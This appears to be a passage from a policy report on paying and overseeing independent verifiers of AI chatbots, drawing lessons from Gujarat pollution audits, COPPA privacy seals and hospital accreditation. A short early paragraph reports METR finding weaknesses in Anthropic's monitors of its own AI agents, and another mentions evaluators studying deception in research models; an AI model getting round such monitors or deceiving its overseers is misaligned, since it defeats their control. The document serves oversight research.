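AVERI, the institute that ran the encrypted test of a Google model, wants to make outside audits normal but does not intend to become an auditor. Its founder, Miles Brundage, advised on policy at OpenAI and left in October 2024 after seven years at the company. He told Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

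At its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Fathom, so AVERI's support for outside audits is not entirely separate from the campaign for IVOs. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check against. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no executives have. These ties matter less because AVERI doesn't do audits itself.

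Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, outsiders run some tests with limited access, much as they did before companies began to embed evaluators. Level 4 is "treaty grade", meaning governments could rely on the audit to enforce an international agreement. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond Level 1 but falls short of Level 4, because no government would accept an inspection that the other side could end or redact.

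The scale grades how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the product is. A label could still help parents, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a certificate was based on an afternoon with the company's files or months inside the company. They would also need to know what the audit covered, because a modest outside test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers would be more useful to them than a treaty-grade audit of biological weapons risk.

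Brundage expects business customers, insurers and investors, as well as governments, to push for audits. Few people have the right skills, so he proposes building mixed teams from accountancy firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities.

### What the evaluators have changed

The clearest documented change to a safeguard came from an exercise that METR (2026) described in March. METR tested the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company had missed, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is modest evidence, because METR judged that none of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report, and repairing a monitor doesn't show how many incidents the repair prevented.

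The Hugging Face inquiry is harder to classify. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and OpenAI was also working on ways to prevent a repeat. But METR did not examine those plans, and CrowdStrike, a security company, was advising OpenAI on them. These facts don't show which improvements, if any, resulted from METR's work.

Other assessments have led to published opinions but no documented change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public benefits from knowing about this disagreement, but the models become safer only if Anthropic acts on it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access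 to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. This gave the public a better-informed account of the risks, which is valuable but does not itself reduce them.

A finding that delayed a release would be stronger evidence than any of these, but the current agreements are poorly suited to producing one. OpenAI's assessors are looking mainly at training and internal use, and none of the terms Transluce lists would let it delay a launch. A company could also postpone a product because of a private warning without saying so publicly, so the public record may understate what evaluators achieve. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

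Evaluators could improve this record with little extra work if they listed their recommendations in each report, then used the next report to state which ones the company had carried out and whether a retest still found the fault. Meta's record on self-harm shows why retesting matters.

### Self-harm and minors

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers self-harm or minors, and METR's published work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk. The expertise exists, though, since Transluce has already tested dozens of models on how they respond to users in crisis.

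An embedded evaluator could use the company's records, which outside testers can't see, to track teenagers' flagged accounts. It would also know immediately if the company loosened its written rules on suicide, as Adam Raine's parents allege OpenAI did, and could object then.

The usual limits on what evaluators can publish would matter less in tests for teenage self-harm. Teenagers use released models, so a ban on discussing internal ones would have little effect. A model's failure rate in conversations about self-harm doesn't help a competitor train a better model, so the company would not have much commercial reason to hide it.

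The bigger obstacle is probably legal. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over its chatbot, and the families' lawyers would want to use any report that found a fault in its safeguards. A company in that position has good reason to let evaluators study deception in its research models but keep them away from teenagers' accounts. It may take a law to give evaluators access to those accounts.

The open letter also asks companies to let embedded evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm, and a teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot should count as one. With the family's consent, clinicians and engineers could study the teenager's chatbot account together and report which safeguards failed. They would be reading only one person's conversations, so they would need a small fraction of the computing METR used.

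## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Under most of the American laws and bills on AI verification, the company would choose its verifier and usually pay it. A randomized experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose or pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors reported more honestly and that the plants then polluted less. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

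### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members, had to be recertified every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

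Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator did little more than formally review the reports because it thought they were too inaccurate to act on.

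### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued as before.

In the reformed system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.

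In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next most accurate quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the study, the colleges also checked some plants in the old system without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The repeat checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes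 without looking suspiciously low.

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false passes by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported fewer passes at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the reformed system. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' readings for suspended particles still bunched below the limit more than readings from the repeat checks did.

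About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. For one common measure of water pollution, even 0.13 standard deviations nearly equals the legal limit. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped, though the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine.

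The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained over the limits. A scheme that published only passes and failures would have missed most of this improvement. This is a good reason for a chatbot verifier to publish failure rates as well as certificates.

### Which change did the work

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the central pool, random assignment, higher fees, repeat checks and pay for accuracy. The researchers had too few plants to test each part on its own.

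There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped about 0.26 standard deviations above its earlier trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the jump suggests that the bonus helped. There are also tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a recent repeat check on one of their clients.

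Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and go on inventing readings. Repeat checks help less if a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, and random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, though the experiment didn't test it. It suggests that a single safeguard, such as the ban in California's SB 813 on pay that depends on the result, may achieve little while the company still chooses the verifier.

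The regulator's power to punish probably mattered as well. In the year before the study, the board had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants. Closure notices and disconnections made up less than 10 percent of its actions when a reading was below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent when a reading was above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of being shut down, and those were the plants that cleaned up. The experiment didn't vary the penalties, so it can't prove that they led those plants to clean up, but that is the most obvious explanation.

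An honest report on a chatbot would also need to lead to consequences. In Gujarat the auditor's report went straight to the regulator, but under Adam's Law the state normally receives the operator's summary.

### When leniency pays

A calculation with invented figures shows how repeat business can tempt a verifier, and why the number of its clients matters. Suppose a verifier has ten chatbot companies as clients, makes $100,000 a year in profit from each, and expects to keep them all for four more years. It then discovers that one of the chatbots gives dangerous replies to teenagers.

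If the verifier fails the chatbot, it loses that client and keeps the other nine, worth $3.6 million. If it passes the chatbot and nobody finds out, it keeps all ten, worth $4 million. If the government finds out, the verifier loses its licence and all ten clients. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, passing the chatbot is worth $3.8 million on average, so the verifier earns more by being lenient. With a 15 percent chance, passing is worth only $3.4 million, less than the $3.6 million it would earn by being honest. The two choices are worth the same at 10 percent.

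For a verifier with n equally valuable clients, the break-even chance of being caught is 1/n, or 20 percent with five clients and 50 percent with two. Suppose the government retests a fifth of certified products, and a retest finds a real fault 60 percent of the time. The chance of being caught is then 12 percent, just enough to deter a verifier with ten clients but far too low for one with two. The required chance would be higher if other clients left after hearing that the verifier was strict, and lower if the verifier cared about its reputation or the teenagers, as many surely would.

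If a fund assigned the clients instead, the verifier would lose nothing by failing a chatbot, and even a small chance of losing its licence would outweigh the benefit of leniency. But a verifier paid a flat fee would be tempted to skip most of the tests, so repeat checks would still be necessary.

### Five ways to pay a verifier

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | What the verifier gains from leniency | What could go wrong |
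|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays | The company | Repeat business | Companies shop for an easy pass |
| Levy into a pooled fund | The fund or a regulator, which assigns one | Little, unless the company offers it other work | The verifier does the minimum, or the industry gains control of the fund |
| Government money | A public agency | More contracts, if officials want a good result | Budget cuts and political pressure |
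| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and the company decides whom to admit | Continued access to the company | Donors lose interest or ignore some harms |
| Insurers | The insurer | More work, if the insurer wants to sell policies quickly | The insurer excludes the harm or keeps the results private |

The Gujarat experiment gives the most support to a pooled fund with assigned verifiers. Anthropic's framework comes close to this, with a common industry fund and random assignment in high-stakes cases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also says that governments and industry should ensure that independent evaluators have funding. But the money in Gujarat's pool was raised for research, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry that paid a levy would try to control the fund's spending.

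A levy on chatbot operators could be based on how many teenage users each has. At ten cents per teenager a year, a company with ten million would pay $1 million and a startup with 50,000 would pay $5,000. This would spare small companies the full cost of an audit, which is about the same for small and large products. But it would also give every operator a reason to undercount its teenage users, so the fund would need its own estimates.

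Having clients pay their verifiers costs the public little, and it doesn't always reward the most lenient verifier. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's old system. A chatbot company that wanted parents to trust its certificate might also pay extra for a strict verifier. But parents would have to know which verifiers were strict, and few would have the time or expertise to find out.

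Government money removes the client's influence and doesn't depend on donors. In a cheaper compromise, companies would pay for the main assessment and the government would pay for repeat checks. By the calculation above, this could work where each verifier has many clients, although Duflo and colleagues doubt that checks alone would be enough.

A verifier funded by donations has no client to please, but it still needs the company to give it access, as METR admitted after its unpaid inquiry into OpenAI's agents. Donors also choose which harms to address, and those who worry mainly about biological weapons might not be interested in a group that wants to test companion apps for self-harm risks.

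Insurers look like good candidates to pay the verifier because they lose money when it misses a fault. A company that insures a chatbot's operator against lawsuits has a reason to hire a strict verifier and to charge more for a dangerous product. Fathom lists access to insurance as one of the rewards for volunteering to be verified.

However, an insurer pays for successful claims, and many harms never lead to one. If one injured family in 20 sued, the insurer would bear only a small part of the damage and would have too little reason to insist on better safeguards. It could also exclude self-harm from the policy, or raise the premium without requiring changes to the chatbot. It might keep a bad assessment private to protect itself in court. Insurance is therefore a useful addition to other checks, but would be a poor replacement for a public standard.

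### Should verifiers earn a bounty for finding faults?

*Both eyes open*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a mathematical model to argue that paying verifiers for each unsafe company they catch would fail. The model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players try different strategies and tend to copy those who do better.

In the model, 50 AI companies race to bring products to market, and 50 verifiers check them. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Each verifier decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, a verifier with good tests catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, and one without them catches none. The companies can tell which kind of verifier they face, but the government can't. A company may choose to be safe only when its verifier has good tests.

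Good tests cost a verifier one unit of profit, and the government offers a payment of 1.2 units. If the government pays only when a verifier catches a company skipping safety, companies behave well whenever their verifier has good tests. That verifier then catches nothing and loses one unit, while a verifier without good tests breaks even. Over time, verifiers stop investing in good tests and companies go back to skipping safety. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a verifier with good tests still has nothing to catch.

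Bova, Di Stefano and Han propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every verifier the 1.2 units, but takes the money back if it discovers that the verifier missed an unsafe company. When companies adjust their behaviour to the verifier, a verifier with good tests now gains 0.2 units and one without them gains nothing. Many verifiers then invest, though some become complacent once the companies are behaving well.

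Gujarat's bonus had more in common with this second scheme than with a bounty. Every auditor received a fee, but those whose readings disagreed most with the repeat checks received less. An auditor couldn't earn more just by reporting more violations. The paper that presents the model warns that a bounty would give a verifier a reason to exaggerate faults.

The result depends on the government discovering what verifiers miss. If it discovered only a fifth of the misses, a verifier without good tests would keep its payment four times out of five and earn an average of 0.96 units, compared with 0.2 for the good verifier. Investing in good tests would be more profitable only if the payment exceeded five units, five times the cost of the tests. For teenage self-harm, a government that waited for deaths to reveal a verifier's mistakes might discover far fewer than a fifth of them. Random repeat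 tests, as in Gujarat, would reveal more.

The model also leaves out collusion between companies and verifiers, and *Both eyes open* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance how many unsafe companies real verifiers would catch. Verifiers might also stay out of the business if missing one fault could lose them the government's payment. Vigilant incentives help less when there are only about ten AI companies, but having only about ten verifiers makes no difference.

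The model also includes a government that does the checking itself. If the government is as good as private verifiers at catching unsafe companies, it reduces risk more, but it also delays more products that society would rather have quickly. The paper treats this as an advantage of private verifiers. For a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, a few weeks' delay seems minor, so the same result could support public testing.

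### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same pipe or chimney, repeat the measurement with the same methods and compare it with a legal limit. Few assessments of catastrophic risk are as cheap or easy to repeat. The researchers tentatively estimated the extra cost of the whole reform, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant, and the benefits at about $7,300.

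Tests for self-harm are somewhere in between. A second verifier could rerun the same simulated conversations fairly cheaply if the company had kept the version of the chatbot that the first verifier tested. Replies would vary from one run to the next, so the second verifier would have to compare failure rates over many conversations. The retest should also be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, and a company could likewise be more careful with accounts it knew belonged to a verifier.

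Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Random assignment would be much less useful with five frontier developers and two or three verifiers, because each developer would soon have worked with every verifier. Companion chatbots have more operators, so assignment could work better there. Assignments might need to last several years, since a verifier may take months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

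The most important difference may be that Gujarat's audits were compulsory, although about three in ten plants failed to submit one in a typical year despite the threat of closure. In a voluntary scheme, a company that disliked its assigned verifier could leave. Assigned verifiers and a levy would therefore fit compulsory audits, such as those under Adam's Law, much better than SB 813's voluntary system.

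## Children's privacy seals in the United States: private certifiers with a legal reward

For more than 25 years the United States has had a voluntary scheme much like the IVO model, but for children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps that serve children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. A company can meet these duties by joining a safe harbor program run by a private body and approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

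### How closely the programs match the IVO model

To become a certifier, an organization sends the FTC its guidelines for members, its business model and its methods for checking members. The FTC invites public comment and has 180 days to decide. eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the rule's current text, requires the guidelines to protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule does. The certifier must also review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines.

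| Step | Children's privacy | IVO model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | FTC writes the rule, and certifiers write guidelines at least as protective | Government sets the outcome, and IVOs write the technical criteria |
| Approving the verifier | FTC | Government licensing body |
| Choosing and paying the verifier | The company | Usually the company |
| Checking | Yearly review of policies, practices and public statements | Controls audit or behavioural test |
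| Reward | A seal, and treatment as compliant | A seal, and in some proposals a presumption of due care |
| Penalty for a lax verifier | FTC can revoke its approval | Government can withdraw its licence |

Under the law, a member that follows its program's guidelines counts as complying with most of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) rule. If a member breaks the guidelines, the FTC can still act, but it must first consider the company's history in the program. In practice, the program, which the member pays, judges the member's conduct first. When the FTC approved a program called kidSAFE, it said that members would usually face the program's own discipline "in lieu of formal FTC investigation".

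The match isn't exact. The FTC's rule mostly prescribes procedures, such as notices to parents, rather than outcomes. The reward also protects companies from a regulator, whereas the early drafts of SB 813 would have protected them from lawsuits by injured people.

### Members and discipline

The law firm Reed Smith (2022) listed six approved programs: the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), iKeepSafe, kidSAFE, PRIVO and TRUSTe. There were still six in 2025, when FTC staff estimated that the privacy rule covered about 6,140 operators. Until that year the programs did not have to publish their membership, so outsiders had no reliable count of how many operators had joined.

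Outsiders couldn't tell how often the programs disciplined members either. The programs reported to the FTC every year, but Public Knowledge (2024), an advocacy group, complained that the reports didn't have to name violators. Angela Campbell, a law professor, told the US Senate that the FTC had not made the reports public. The Center for Digital Democracy (2015), another advocacy group, went to court to get them.

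The best-known case of discipline shows why secrecy matters. CARU expelled Miniclip, a games company, but Miniclip kept telling users it was a member until mid-2019. National Law Review's *Addressing Possible Limits of COPPA Safe Harbors* calls the expulsion a "rare termination". FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra argued that secrecy about violations made it harder for the FTC to pursue companies within the five-year legal time limit. He also wanted the FTC to vote regularly on whether to renew each program, instead of what IAPP reported as "lifetime approvals".

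Few expulsions could mean that members behave well or that nobody checks them closely. Regulators concluded that the certifiers in at least two of the programs had not checked members closely enough.

### TRUSTe and Aristotle

TRUSTe sold several kinds of privacy seal, including one for children's sites. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed to report more about its children's program. Its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said the skipped reviews were less than 10 percent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

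If that is right, TRUSTe carried out most of its reviews. But the settlement comes to less than $200 for each review it skipped, which is probably less than a proper review costs. A certifier that cared only about money could have saved some by skipping reviews and paying the penalty.

New York's case, in April 2017, was about the children's program itself. According to the law firm Hunton, the state's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages on "most or all" of its 32 customers' websites for outside tracking software. Stein (2017) explains in *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* that TRUSTe had also taken clients' word without checking it. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to new measures.

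One of those customers was Hasbro, the toy company. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that three other companies paid $835,000 over tracking on children's sites, while Hasbro paid no fine. The legal reward can therefore help a company whose certifier did its job badly. That may be fair to Hasbro, which had paid for a review and could reasonably rely on it, but it is less fair to the children whose data the trackers collected. An IVO's certificate would create the same problem for a family whose child had come to harm.

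TRUSTe kept its approval after both cases. Only Aristotle's program, which the FTC had approved in 2012, lost its place in the scheme's first two decades. In 2021 the agency warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough, and found the reply inadequate. Staff then said they would recommend revoking its approval, and Aristotle withdrew on 1 June before the commissioners could vote. Its head told MediaPost that Aristotle had never intentionally failed to follow the standards (*Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*).

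When the Federal Trade Commission announced the removal, its acting consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the bodies that police them. Aristotle's members also lost their favourable treatment. Ball proposed the same collective penalty for AI verifiers, and here the regulator was willing to impose it.

But one removal in 20 years is a weak threat. If five programs were running on average, each had about a 1% chance of losing its approval in a given year. A careless program must face a higher risk than that, but TRUSTe's experience suggests that a certifier can stay in business even after regulators catch it twice.

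### Were sites with a seal more trustworthy?

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested TRUSTe's general privacy seal, which carried no COPPA protection. He started with about half a million of the most popular websites, from a list supplied by a large American internet provider. He then compared TRUSTe's membership in January 2006 with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

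SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of the sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It shrank but persisted when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which can be rated untrustworthy for more reasons.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to join. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a dubious site gains a lot because users have seen the same seal on sites that turned out to be honest. Dubious applicants fail if the certifier checks them properly. But Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier earns a fee for each seal it issues and nothing for turning an applicant away.

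A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. A user who knew this should have trusted a site less if it had the seal. Edelman suggests that such seals persist because some users never learn this, or learn it slowly.

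The trend over time fits that account. Among all TRUSTe members, including those not on the provider's list, the untrustworthy share rose from 1.8 percent in January 2000 to 3.4 percent in January 2006. This evidence is only suggestive, because Edelman had to assume that sites SiteAdvisor rated as bad had always been bad.

BBBOnLine's rival seal seemed to do better. SiteAdvisor rated only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites on the list as untrustworthy. About seven would have been typical for a group that size, so the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on their own assessments. BBBOnLine was also slower and had a backlog of applicants. It issued only 631 certificates and then closed to new applicants. A strict verifier can evidently lose out to a lenient one, though the delays may have put companies off as much as the standards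 did.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. TRUSTe said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful site had to make changes first. It had also expelled Gratis Internet, a company that New York later sued for selling users' data. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation program "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy."

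The privacy objection has some merit, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. But most users probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe to deal with, and SiteAdvisor's ratings were a fair measure of that.

Edelman had named four bad members of TRUSTe. TRUSTe replied that two had left, one had appeared on its list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for testing. Edelman answered that one of the two former members, a maker of software that could install itself without consent, had held TRUSTe's seal for at least eight months.

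TRUSTe's strongest point is compatible with Edelman's result. If every applicant had to improve, the seal may have made members better than they would otherwise have been, even though they were still worse than other sites. Edelman couldn't measure that improvement because he compared members with non-members. A government deciding whether to set up a scheme would want to know how much members improve, but a parent choosing an app needs to know how members compare with other apps.

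### Certified children's apps

For children's apps, the seal does carry the legal reward. A later study, *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018), ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and found that a majority were potentially breaking COPPA. The 237 apps certified by a safe harbor program did little better than the rest, and may have done worse in some respects, according to *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* (Nazerian, 2018). An article in Bloomberg Law defended the programs and pointed out that PRIVO publishes an app-by-app list of its members.

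The tests found potential violations, some of which a lawyer might have cleared. Still, a small research team was able to examine thousands of apps by observing how the apps behaved. The year before, New York had accused TRUSTe of failing to run scans for a few dozen customers. The technology for behavioural testing was available, but TRUSTe had little reason to use it.

### The 2025 rule

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires the programs to disclose more, mainly to the FTC. Each program must now give the agency a yearly report that lists all current members, all approved sites and apps, and all members that have left. The report must also describe each disciplinary action and the program's business model, including any other services it sells to members, and attach complaints about members' violations. From 2028, programs must also report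 every three years on the technology they use for their checks.

Programs had to publish a list of their members and each member's certified products by July 2025, and must update it every six months. ESRB had warned that parents might think all of a listed company's products were certified, so the FTC required the list to be specific. For example, if a program has certified an app for only one type of phone, the list must say so.

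The FTC decided not to publish the assessments themselves, saying that they may contain confidential information and that publicity could discourage programs from identifying faults. It also decided not to write a conflict-of-interest rule, although one commenter had objected that some programs may sell advice to the companies they assess. A program doesn't have to report a fault as discipline if the member fixes it promptly and the program takes no formal action. This is sensible for small faults, but a program whose members fail often could still send the FTC a clean disciplinary record.

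BBB National Programs, which runs CARU, welcomes the changes in *Foghorn Whistle Blows* and expects them to help parents and policymakers see the value of the programs. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether members comply better since the changes. The first fuller reports were due in October 2025, but they go to the FTC, so outsiders would have to retest certified apps to see whether compliance has improved.

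### A voluntary seal for teenagers' chatbots

Privacy compliance differs from physical safety because a scan can directly detect a privacy violation, such as a forbidden tracker, while a chatbot that passes every test may still contribute to a death. COPPA also covers only children under 13, so the programs' record is weak evidence of how companies treat most teenagers. None of these studies measured whether a seal reduced harm to children.

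Seals for chatbots would have the same problem with who applies, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 60 chatbots, of which 40 are safe and 20 are not. The makers of ten safe ones apply for a seal, and all ten pass. The makers of 15 unsafe ones apply because they have more need to reassure parents, and the verifier rejects ten of them. Five of the 15 chatbots with a seal are then unsafe. That is one in three, the same as among all 60, so the seal doesn't help parents pick a safe chatbot, even though the verifier rejected two thirds of the unsafe applicants.

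If the law required all 60 chatbots to apply, the same verifier would pass the 40 safe ones and about seven unsafe ones, so only about one in seven chatbots with the seal would be unsafe. Requiring every chatbot to apply makes the seal more informative even if the test doesn't improve.

A strict enough test could have a similar effect in a voluntary scheme, because companies that expected to fail would not apply. Parents could then treat a missing seal as a warning, if most safe chatbots had one. A lenient test attracts the companies that most need to reassure parents. Choosing who may act as a verifier therefore matters even more when applying is voluntary.

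A legal reward might persuade careful companies to join, as Ball hoped, or it might appeal most to companies that expect to be sued. Without one, as under SB 813, companies would join mainly for the marketing value. If Edelman is right, that value is probably greatest for companies that parents don't already trust.

The market for such seals may have begun to form. kidSAFE's page *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor*, which promotes "deemed compliance" with the privacy law, also lists an "AI Developer Seal" among its products. But when the FTC proposed that safe harbor programs review members' data security as well as their privacy practices, kidSAFE objected that this would exceed the programs' competence. A state that licenses chatbot verifiers should therefore approve each verifier for particular harms, and require evidence that a verifier can test for self-harm before letting it certify chatbots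 on that subject.

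## Hospitals, workplaces and breast implants: whether certification reduced harm

Whether certification reduces harm is easier to study in fields where, unlike children's privacy, somebody already counts the harm.

| Field | Who certifies | Who pays | Where the count of harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospitals | Private accreditors, mainly The Joint Commission | The hospital | Government insurance records of deaths and readmissions |
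| Workplaces with the OHSAS 18001 safety standard | Private certification bodies | The employer | A government survey of workplace injuries |
| Breast implants in Europe | Private "notified bodies" that governments designate | The manufacturer | Reports of ruptured implants |

### Hospitals

An American hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, must be inspected. It can pay a private accreditor that the government has approved, or have a state agency inspect it. About three quarters of hospitals pay an accreditor. This is close to the IVO model, except that a hospital can choose a public inspector instead.

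In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014. They counted deaths within 30 days of admission and readmissions within 30 days of discharge, for 15 common illnesses and six kinds of surgery. They adjusted for the patients' ages and other illnesses and for each hospital's size, type and location.

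| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. That may be slightly too strong. The gap among medical patients is four deaths per 1,000, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. The gap met the usual standard for statistical significance, but not the stricter one the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons. However, they expected hospitals with more money to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is.

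Because every hospital in the study had some kind of inspector, the comparison can't show whether inspection saves lives. It does show that hospitals with private inspectors had no clear advantage over those with public ones, which counts against the claim that private verifiers do this work better than a government can. Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditors may have concentrated on hospitals' facilities and procedures instead of on what happened to patients. A controls audit of a chatbot's operator would likewise examine the company's procedures instead of what happened to users.

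Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. But the comparisons that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that didn't, and a well-run hospital would probably both follow the standards and have fewer deaths. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, avoided this problem by comparing mortality before and after accreditation. Mortality was lower afterwards, but treatment might have improved over the same years regardless of accreditation.

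Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, replied to Lam and colleagues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is a reasonable test of whether accreditors achieve their aims, but patients choosing a hospital mostly want to know whether they are more likely to survive there.

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, so the week of its visit is close to random. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett and colleagues) used this to compare patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality was lower among patients admitted during an inspection, but then returned to its earlier level. Hospitals evidently did better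 while they were being inspected, which is another reason for a verifier to test chatbots often and without notice.

### Workplaces

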